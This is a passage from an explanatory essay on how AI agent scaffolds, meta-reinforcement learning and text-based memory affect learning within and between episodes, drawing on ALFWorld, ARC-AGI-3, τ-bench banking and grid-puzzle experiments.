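Ferraz and colleagues measured the first figure themselves but took the second from *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) by Liu, Wang and colleagues, and they warn that comparisons across papers are only qualitative. The two rows may not cover the same games, because the exact ReAct score, 17.14%, matches 24 successes in 140 games but no whole number of successes in the held-out set's 134 games. When Liu and colleagues compared methods under the same conditions, ReAct beat chain-of-thought prompting by 17.1% to 14.3% on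 ALFWorld and by 15.3% to 5.1% on WebShop. The low score shows that the loop can't make a weak model competent, but it is poor evidence that the loop does harm.

Weak evidence suggests that ReAct makes newer models perform worse. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on 15 simulated retail customer-service tasks, using each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. Every model scored lowest with ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.53 with ReAct and 0.73 with a scaffold that used the model's built-in tool-calling format. None of the differences was statistically significant, and repeating one of the tests changed its score by 0.13. Still, a prompting format from 2022 could plausibly hinder models that have since been trained to call tools in another format.

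### Adding an ability and eliciting one

If an agent does much better with a scaffold, the scaffold may have added an ability to the system by doing part of the work itself, or it may have elicited an ability the model already had. One way to tell which is to run the same scaffold with a different model.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested how much of an agent's performance came from its scaffold. In their benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, retries failed requests and removes duplicates. The original scaffold did all of this in ordinary code. With it, the models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then handed the decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On a task with duplicate records, Claude Fable 5 still got everything right, but Llama 3.3 70B,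 whose perfect score had depended on the scaffold's code, fell to zero, partly because it failed to write out the records it had fetched.

Other scaffolds leave far more to the model, and it is harder to separate their effects from the model's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The benefit of a scaffold seems to depend on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. This is what one would expect if scaffolds mostly elicit abilities, because models differ in what they can already do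 and in the formats they trained with.

In the investment banking tasks of *BankerToolBench* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds made only a modest difference to the quality of the work, though it changed the running time substantially. Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested each of ten models with seven scaffolds. The correlation between a model's average score and its sensitivity to the scaffold was −0.73 with a pass mark of 0.8, but +0.16 when only full marks counted.

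### Does a scaffold give a model the ability to learn?

The scaffold's loop gives the model feedback from the world, a record of the run, and another turn in which to correct a mistake. Without these, a model could not learn from its actions. It cannot know from training, for example, what is in cabinet 2 today. But the model still has to draw the right conclusion from what it sees.

GPT-4o often failed to correct a rejected request in the trade-records benchmark. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran it 30 times on the task with duplicate records. In every run, the model first asked for page 0, and the service rejected the request because the numbering started at 1. In 14 runs the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections and went on to solve the task. In the other 16 it sent the same request four to nine times, gave up and submitted nothing useful. The instructions and the response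 to the first request were identical in all 30 runs. The error message wrongly marked the request as worth retrying, which may have misled the model, but the model had the same chance to learn under the scaffold each time.

Training can greatly improve how well a model uses experience. Ferraz and colleagues gave Gemma 3-4B, another small model, records of earlier attempts at similar ALFWorld tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 4.9% of the hard tasks with these records in its context. After fine-tuning on easier tasks without records, it solved 3.3% when given records in the test. When the fine-tuning examples also contained records, it solved 73.8%. The same training did not help Gemma on the hard tasks of a second benchmark, which covers simple science experiments, so what it learned about using experience was not general.

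A scaffold adds some of the conditions for learning within an episode, and it can store information between episodes. But the ability to draw a useful lesson comes mainly from the model's training.

### What the loop leaves out

An agent using ReAct retains nothing it has learned once its context ends. Later systems such as Reflexion and Voyager save lessons or pieces of code for reuse.

The loop also has no rule for choosing what to keep. It appends a fruitless search and an important discovery in exactly the same way. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, show what a rule might look like for a scaffold whose prompts, memory and skills change over time. Their system accepts a proposed change only if

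$$\Delta \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad D \le B$$

and the changed scaffold still produces valid output. Here Δ is the improvement on the current task and δ the smallest improvement worth having, while *D* counts the earlier test cases that the change would break and *B* is the number it may break. With a frozen Qwen model on ALFWorld, average success across task types rose from 47.1% with a fixed scaffold to 61.7% with *B* = 0, and to 63.0% with no limit on breakage. Without the limit, however, performance on earlier task types fell by an average of 10.9% from its best level, compared with 2.6% under the strict rule. A scaffold can evidently forget even when the weights never change. The rule also needs a stock of old cases with known criteria for success, which an agent in an ordinary office may not have.

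Nothing in the loop rewards exploration either. In WebShop, human experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often than the ReAct agent, and they succeeded in 59.6% of cases, compared with 40.0% for the agent. Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to explore, but the objective above counts only rewards from the current run. Suppose a programming agent could spend ten minutes learning how a company's test system works, but didn't need to know this to fix the current bug. Under that objective, it would get no reward for doing so, however much time it would save on the next hundred jobs.

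## What learning within an episode requires

An agent that gets better during a job has to do several things well, and it can fail at any one of them. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a small game in which these parts are easy to see. An agent has to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, without stepping into a hole. It moves up, down, left and right using four buttons, A to D. Each new environment shuffles the buttons into one of 24 possible arrangements, without revealing to the agent which button does what.

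### Five abilities on a frozen lake

The agent can find out what the buttons do only by pressing them, so it has to explore. On open ice, pressing A shows which way A moves the agent and cuts the 24 possible arrangements to six. Pressing B then cuts them to two, and pressing C leaves only one. Pressing A again would reveal nothing new, and pressing an unknown button next to a hole might end the attempt. Good exploration means choosing an action that rules out many possibilities at a risk worth taking.

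The agent also has to infer rules from what it sees. Suppose it starts in the top left corner, presses A and stays where it is. A must then mean up or left, which leaves 12 arrangements. A careless agent might conclude that A does nothing. If it later presses A in the middle of the lake and moves left, it has to revise that belief and drop any plan based on it.

Suppose the agent falls into a hole on its ninth move. That move ended the attempt, but the mistake may have come on the second move, when the agent misread what pressing B did. To learn from the fall, the agent has to identify the mistake that caused it. It also has to apply the lesson on its fortieth move, when the observation behind the lesson is far back in the context or has dropped out of it.

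Models fail at these steps separately. GPT-4o had evidence that its request was wrong but did not revise it, and asked an unreliable service for page 0 up to nine times in a row. Qwen3.6-27B gathered useful information but played worse with it in another of Chen and colleagues' games, where the agent looks for low-cost paths across a grid with hidden costs. It did better on its first task than on later ones, when its prompt also contained the costs it had uncovered and its own notes.

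### How a model with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) explains how a network can learn without changing its weights. A reinforcement learning algorithm that learns as it acts is a rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next action. A language model with the history in its context is also such a rule. In this formal sense, every agent with a record of its own actions runs a learning algorithm, though that algorithm may learn very poorly.

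Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that the algorithm can be a familiar one. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take *n* examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and a linear model that predicts $w \cdot x$. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error (halved, by convention) gives

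$$w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction for a new input } x \text{ is}\qquad \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where η is the size of the step. The second expression compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by similarity. Attention, the operation with which a transformer draws on earlier text, does the same kind of thing. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all large language models.) A simplified attention layer with suitable weights can therefore make exactly the prediction that a trained linear model would make, without training anything. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on such problems came to behave very much like this construction.

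Laskin and colleagues moved from prediction to action in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records from a long stretch of what came before. Because the algorithm improved over the course of each record, the transformer had to model that improvement to predict well. On new tasks from the same family, the transformer got better from attempt to attempt without any change to its weights.

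These results show that in-context learning can be real learning and not just recall, but they don't show that a large model trained on text runs gradient descent internally when it reads three examples. The networks were small, and researchers tested them on the same kind of problem used in training. The tasks in each family also differed only in limited ways, such as the location of the reward in a small world. A transformer could learn to handle that variation and still fail in a world with different rules. Algorithm distillation also needs a working learner to copy, and Steven Byrnes questions how much of the learner it copies.

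### Why training on single attempts gives no reason to explore

If every model with a history is already some learning algorithm, training determines how good that algorithm is, and much depends on what the training rewards. Suppose an agent must choose among three doors. A safe door always gives a reward of 0.6. Of the two unknown doors, one gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which.

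With one attempt, the agent should take the safe door, because it pays 0.6 and an unknown door pays 0.5 on average. With three attempts and a memory of the earlier ones, it should start with an unknown door. Half the time that door pays 1, and the agent opens it twice more for a total of 3. Otherwise it pays 0, so the agent knows that the other unknown door pays 1 and opens it twice for a total of 2. The average is 2.5, against 1.8 for taking the safe door three times. Over *T* attempts, exploring first yields *T* − 0.5 on average and playing safe yields 0.6*T*, so exploring is better when there are at least two attempts.

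Training that scores each attempt separately, with no memory of the others, will push an agent towards the safe door every time. If the agent then gets three attempts in deployment, it will probably collect 1.8, because training gave it no reason to explore and no practice at using what it finds.

A single attempt can be long enough for exploration to help before it ends. For example, ordinary reinforcement learning will reward an agent for reading the logs before it edits any code if this leads to a working fix. A language model may also have learned to explore from its training text. But training on single attempts does not reward exploration that helps only in later attempts, such as learning how a company's test system works.

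The remedy is to train the agent on its total reward over several attempts that share a context. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process produces another. The outer process changes the agent's weights over many tasks. In the inner process, the agent uses its context to adapt to the current task, and the outer process rewards it for adapting well.

### LaMer: three attempts at the same puzzle

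Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied this idea to a language model under the name LaMer. They use "episode" for a single attempt. Their agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting position, and stops when it succeeds. After a failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The reflection and the record of the failed attempt both stay in its context. Training maximises

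$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\, r_t^{(n)}\Big]$$

where $r_t^{(n)}$ is the reward at step *t* of attempt *n*. The inner sum is the usual objective for a single attempt. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later attempts count, and Jiang and colleagues normally used 0.6. With that value and the three doors, exploring first would be worth 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.46, and playing safe 1.18. Exploration would stop paying only if the factor fell below about 0.21.

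They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on three tasks. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares, in MineSweeper it works out where the mines are, and WebShop is the simulated shop from the ReAct experiments. The comparison below is with GiGPO, the best of the four methods they tried for training on single attempts. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update.

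| Success rate (%) | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Models trained on single attempts hardly improved when given two more, while models trained with LaMer gained 13 to 30 points. On MineSweeper and WebShop, the LaMer model did worse on its first attempt, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate reward to gain information.

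The rise in success over three attempts doesn't prove that the model learned from its failures, because an agent that merely tries something different each time will also succeed more often. If all the MineSweeper boards were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a 44% chance of success would become 83% within three attempts. LaMer produced more varied play than ordinary training, but variety alone can't explain the rise, since the untrained model's play varied even more and it solved fewer than 13% of the tasks in each of the three environments within three attempts.

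Better evidence comes from varying what the model carried from one attempt to the next. LaMer reached 56.4% on Sokoban with only its reflections in context, slightly more than with both the reflections and the records of earlier attempts, and 34.8% with only the records. The reflections alone also did best on MineSweeper and WebShop. A short diagnosis of a failure was therefore more useful than a complete record of it, which a ReAct loop also provides. The model had learned to write good diagnoses because training credited them with the next attempt's reward.

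Some of what LaMer learned extended to harder versions of the same puzzles. It kept its lead as Jiang and colleagues added boxes or mines, and was still about 10 points ahead on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 points ahead on the hardest MineSweeper boards. They also trained models on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, against 36.0%. These gains are useful, but cooling an object is similar to heating one, which the models had already trained on. Jiang and colleagues claim only that LaMer generalises to harder environments of the same kind or to fairly similar ones. The method also took about twice as long to train, because the attempts have to run one after another.

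People at work rarely get to repeat exactly the same task from the same starting position until they succeed. In MineSweeper, an agent that remembers where it hit a mine has an advantage only on that board. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents over a series of games against an opponent, likewise keeps the task or opponent fixed throughout.

### Connect the Dots: different tasks in the same place

Chen and colleagues' training is closer to ordinary work. Their agent solves a series of different tasks in one environment, and between tasks it rewrites a note about what it has learned. On the frozen lake, the map changes from task to task but the buttons keep their meaning, so a good note lists what each button does. Only the note carries over, so this is strictly learning between episodes, but it trains the same abilities to explore, infer and reuse what it learns.

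Their main technical problem was credit assignment. For a series of *S* tasks numbered from 0, they score the agent's work on task *j* by

$$R_j = \frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell$$

which is the average reward from that task and all later ones. Suppose an agent fails the first of four tasks while it tests the buttons and then solves the other three. Its first run scores 0.75, whereas training on separate tasks would give it 0. The algorithm compares this score with the average for other runs at the same point in the series and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing the note earns almost nothing in itself, so the model improves at it through the rewards from later tasks.

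A simpler approach, used in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, is to add up all the rewards in a series of runs and credit the total to everything the agent did. A careless last run would then share the credit for three good ones. Chen and colleagues found in early experiments that this approach didn't work on the frozen lake, although they had an interest in a comparison that favoured their own method.

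Before training, Qwen3-8B earned an average reward of 0.18 on the first task in a series and 0.28 on the fourth. After training, it earned 0.45 on the first and 0.76 on the fourth. Much of the increase on the fourth task came from playing better in general, since the first task also improved by 0.27. But the benefit of the three earlier tasks also roughly tripled, from 0.10 to 0.31. Even a skilled agent couldn't get close to a perfect score on the first task, because it doesn't yet know what its buttons do. If it starts with holes on three sides, it will fall in on its first move three times out of four.

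The improvement carried over to larger lakes and to series of eight tasks. The model also did better in two environments it had never trained on, a game about combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal, though, later tasks in a series went no better than early ones, so the model was probably not using what it had learned from one task in the next. Chen and colleagues suspect the tasks had too little in common. When the model repeated a single terminal task, later attempts did go better. They say the cause of the transfer needs more investigation.

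They also trained Qwen3.6-27B on three harder kinds of problem, including inferring a physical system's equation from measurements. On the same kinds of problem in new settings, the trained model roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger general model, which was limited to low reasoning effort. Neither this result nor LaMer's comes close to an agent that can learn any new job, but both show that training can improve the ability to learn in context, much as it improves other abilities.

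### Do people keep improving where models stop?

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that a language model that can't do something in a few hours usually can't do it in a few days either, whereas people's chances of success level off or keep rising the longer they work. People often fail at a step early in a task, repeat it many times and soon get it right almost every time, even when millions of words' worth of experience separate them from their earlier successes. He doubts that a model could do the same by looking back over its context.

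If he is right, models should do badly in an unfamiliar world where each stage builds on what the player learned in the one before. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to testing this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player isn't told in advance what the objects are, what the inputs do to them, or what completes a level. People typically need a few minutes for a game, and the designers aimed for at most about 20 minutes.

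According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine ideas from earlier levels. To prevent success by luck, the foundation ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps and checked that they never completed a level after the tutorial. It also tried to make each game new, and counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

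The score measures how much experience the player needs, counting only actions in the game and not thinking. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a model gets full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than the baseline, partial credit if it needs more, and no credit if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more.

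ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%, and to 99.9%

The best model scored about 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores are for games that ARC Prize does not publish. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many news reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

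The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In July, after Sol's low score surprised them, OpenAI researchers found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

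ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, likewise lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. With this harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including "none", compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The results at "none" are hard to explain mainly by the preservation of private reasoning, because there should be little of it to preserve. Better handling of the history may matter just as much.

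Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But human players keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, is the fairer test for comparing how well people and models learn during a run, even though outsiders can't read that reasoning.

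A harness can also structure how a model learns. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far, revise it when a prediction failed, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with the same weights that had scored 13.3%. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Still, most of the difference must come from making the model test and correct its hypotheses about the rules, which Sol evidently could do but didn't do reliably by itself.

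### What the games say about Gwern's claim

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It could not have done this without learning the rules as it played and using them in later levels. Part of this process is visible in its notes from the standard harness, where it tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. For example, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. Gwern's claim no longer holds as a general statement that models can't build on experience during a run.

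His observation about long tasks may still be right, because the games are short, they follow fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A week of work on a large program has none of these properties. ARC Prize also noticed that the leading models' results are almost binary. Once a model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This is closer to Gwern's picture of models that either can do something or can't than to the way a person gradually learns.

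The scores also don't show what happens after repeated failure at the same step, which is what his claim is mostly about. Testing that would require comparing the tenth try at a step with the second, among people and models that failed the first. The human results would need careful interpretation, because people who are getting nowhere tend to give up, and the success rate among those who remain will rise even if nobody learns. Records of moves don't show when a player changed their mind, either. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) has people think aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, which should make it easier to see how they revise their beliefs.

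Training could also explain part of Astra's score. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had probably trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of tasks like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. A developer could similarly generate thousands of small games with hidden rules. This would be large-scale meta-reinforcement learning, and a model that learned new games quickly as a result would really be learning them. But its skill might not extend much beyond similar games, just as the model that trained on frozen lakes carried little from one terminal task to the next.

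## Carrying lessons between episodes as text

Most systems that carry experience from one episode to the next as text go through the same cycle. Take the programming agent that discovered its company's tests need a database. The scaffold records the run. A model, often the same one that did the work, reads the record and writes a lesson such as "if the tests fail with connection errors, start the database". The scaffold stores the lesson, and weeks later an agent with a similar job searches the store and reads the lesson into its context. If the company has since moved to a hosted database, a person or the system must revise or delete the lesson.

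A lesson helps only if recording, extraction, storage, retrieval and revision all work. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### What the systems store

The simplest thing to store is the raw case, the complete record of a run. But it is long, and the next agent has to work out what mattered, so many systems store written lessons instead.

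An early example, *Reflexion* (2023), turns a success-or-failure signal or a score into a written summary and adds it to the context of the next "episode", which here means another attempt at the same task. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Reflexion agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points after 12 rounds. But a typical lesson might tell the agent to look for the lamp on desk 1, which would not help in another house.

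*CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent meant to learn lessons that also apply to new tasks and environments. The agent works in ScienceWorld, a text simulation with tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. After each attempt, a model rewrites the agent's list of lessons, using the latest attempt and the three most recent versions of the list. Each lesson must state that one thing is necessary for another or does not contribute to it, with "may" for weak evidence and "should" for strong evidence. Before the agent starts a new task or enters a new environment, the model also writes a more general list based on the agent's best earlier attempts.

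CLIN scored 23 points higher than Reflexion when it repeated the same task in the same environment. In new environments, its general list of lessons raised its first-attempt score by 4 points and further attempts added another 17, so CLIN gained far more from practising there than from earlier lessons. On new tasks, the list added 13 points and further attempts another 7.

Voyager, another system from 2023, stores skills as code. According to Majumder and colleagues, it plays Minecraft and builds a library of programs from detailed feedback on its failures. A stored program does the same thing every time, and a scaffold can test it before saving it, which is harder to do with advice. But a program only helps with work that someone can spell out as exact steps.

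An agent can also save changes to its scaffold. Kang and colleagues save all the changeable parts together as one version, because changing one part can break another. Their system completed a sequence of 50 Minecraft tasks, while one with a fixed scaffold got stuck after 15.

Notes files are a looser arrangement. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent writes local observations in one file and broader advice in another, and it can revise both. The scaffold separately keeps the original record, including images, and the agent can't change it. In one run, the agent noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to go back for food. The note alone would not have revealed the mistake, but when the agent enlarged the original image, it saw that the animal was a wolf and corrected both the note and the plan.

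### A simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether an agent can learn from the kind of feedback that ordinary work produces. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. It went through all 97 tasks four times.

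The baseline agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. The learning agent could also search its own lessons, though it started with none. In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the full sequence of correct actions after each failure. It then wrote a rule for what to do when a customer behaved in a certain way. If it had failed and hadn't been given the correct actions, it could only write down what to avoid.

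| Attempts that succeeded | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored lessons | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Lessons from verdicts alone | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Lessons from verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Corrections therefore made Mistral Large succeed 2.6 times as often. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline had never solved, compared with five when it had only verdicts. A second baseline run would probably have solved a few of the 84 by luck, but is unlikely to have solved 22. The timing also suggests that the lessons caused the improvement. In the first round, Mistral solved nine tasks with corrections and six without any stored lessons, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth round, it solved 23 with corrections, while the baseline hadn't improved.

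A correction contains the answer to the task, though, and the agent then met the same task again. It couldn't simply replay the answer, because the customer's words varied and it had to recognise which rule applied. But it showed little sign of learning anything about banking in general. By the end of the first round it had lessons from dozens of other tasks, yet its first attempts were still no better than the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. Mistral also never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, although it received the correct actions after every failure.

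Each model also did better when it could read the store the other had built. Mistral did better with Sonnet's lessons than with its own, even compared with its own fourth round, when it solved 24% of the tasks. Both models had learned from corrections, so Sonnet probably wrote more useful rules. An advantage of text is that a company can switch to a different model and keep its notes. Each condition ran only once, so a second run could change these numbers somewhat. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

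### When rewriting makes memory worse

The bank experiment had four rounds, but an agent that updates its notes after every job would revise them hundreds of times a year. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated revision affects such notes, using puzzles in which a model has to write a program that changes a coloured grid. In each puzzle, one of six rules selects some of the shapes, such as the largest, and one of seven operations, such as recolouring, changes them.

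GPT-5.4 worked through 400 such puzzles and their correct solutions, updating its lessons after each one. The researchers then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds. They also varied what it could do with its earlier lessons.

| What GPT-5.4 could consult | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that it could rewrite after every puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
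| Lessons that it could add or delete but not reword | 64.0% |
| Lessons written without seeing the earlier ones and never changed | 70.0% |
| The original puzzles and solution programs | 76.6% |

Constant rewriting erased most of the benefit of experience. The score had been higher, at 51.8%, after 100 puzzles, so the next 300 made the memory worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to details lost when the model first writes a lesson. But original solutions described in words rather than code scored only 70.4%, so the missing code may explain most of the gap. Either way, rewriting lessons lowered the score much more than first writing them did.

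In the paper's most striking result, GPT-5.4 repeatedly turned the correct solutions to 19 puzzles into lessons. It had solved all 19 without any memory, but with the lessons its success rate on them fell to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show it is the success rate.) Part of this fall may come from how the puzzles were chosen. GPT-5.4's results vary from run to run, so puzzles chosen because it solved them will tend to look harder the next time, even without lessons.

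A larger set of 33 puzzles gives better evidence. GPT-5.4's average success rate was 58.5% without memory. Over ten runs with memory, it averaged 55.1% after one pass through the material and 38.5% after the tenth. The first pass barely changed the average, but it changed which puzzles the model could solve and made both its failures and its successes more consistent. After that pass, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

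### Why over-general lessons cause errors

A useful lesson includes both what to do and when to do it, and rewriting tends to damage the second part. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 had merged everything into one lesson, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. This was right for some of the puzzles, but the model then applied it to a puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. It got none of the ten test grids right, compared with all ten when it had no memory.

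Suppose a lesson fits a share *p* of an agent's tasks and raises success on them by *g*. If the agent wrongly applies it to a share *q* of its tasks and lowers success there by *h*, the overall change is

$$\text{net effect} = p\,g - q\,h$$

A lesson that applies to 10% of tasks and raises success on them by 40 percentage points raises overall success by 4 points. If a rewrite keeps the advice but drops the condition for when it applies, the agent might also follow it on another 30% of tasks and lower success on those by 20 points. That would lower overall success by 6 points, leaving a net loss of 2 points.

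A note about the database could also lose detail as it is rewritten. "If the tests fail with connection errors, start the database" might become "if many tests fail, suspect the environment" and later "if tests fail, suspect the environment". An agent that follows the last version will restart services even when its own faulty code is causing the failures.

Early mistakes can also spread, because the model reads its old lessons when it writes new ones. In one run that included failed attempts, GPT-5.4 turned a recurring bug in its failed programs into a detailed rule about moving the strokes of letter-like shapes. None of the puzzles used such a rule, but two of the five lessons left at the end described it.

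### How far the result extends

Zhang and colleagues found similar declines with published memory systems and with a coding agent that was free to manage its own memory. With the coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 updates. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Each test had only 50 puzzles, and a peak is partly luck, so comparing it with the final score exaggerates the decline. Sonnet's final score was also still higher than its score without memory.

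The puzzles favour raw cases, too. Six rules and seven operations allow at most 42 combinations, so 400 solved puzzles probably include a close match for almost any new one. An agent with more varied work would find fewer close matches and need general lessons more. The researchers also gave the model all its lessons at once during testing. A system that retrieved only the relevant ones might avoid some of the errors.

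LaMer's agents, by contrast, did better with short reflections than with full records of their attempts. But LaMer trained its model to write those reflections, and the model immediately used them on the same puzzle, without having to merge them with hundreds of others.

Revision can also improve a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After finding the same kinds of object in later episodes, the agent revised its notes to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves that searching takes. This is one chosen example, so it shows that a model can correct its notes but not how often it does.

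Much seems to depend on when the model writes a lesson. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that writing one too early can generalise from too little evidence or amplify an initial mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 43.2% to 59.0% when it saw 32 puzzles before each update instead of one, but this was still well below its score with the original cases. On this evidence, the safest design is to keep the original cases, wait for several similar ones before writing a lesson, and delete bad lessons instead of rewording them.

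### A year of work and a million-token window

Keeping every original case avoids bad rewriting, but a busy agent soon has too many of them. Suppose an agent reads and writes one million tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models process, and works 250 days a year. Suppose also that its context window holds one million tokens, all of them free for old records. After a year, the share of its experience that fits is

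$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{250} = 0.4\%$$

The context window holds one day's work, and one ten times as large would hold two working weeks. The problem is choosing what the model should read, not storing the text, since 250 million tokens take up only about a gigabyte, which fits on any laptop.

The agent could try to summarise every job. At 20 jobs a day, it would have 5,000 summaries after a year, and at 200 tokens each, or roughly 150 English words, they would fill the whole context window and leave no room for the current job. The agent could instead search its records, but if it reads 20,000 tokens of old material before each job, it has to pick out the right 0.008% of the year's records.

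An agent that sees a connection error can easily search its records for the same error message. But suppose the useful lesson is that many simultaneous failures usually have a common cause, which the agent learned from a broken database a year ago. If today's problem is a set of financial reports that all show the wrong total, the two cases may share almost no words, so the agent has to notice the similarity before it knows there is anything to look for.

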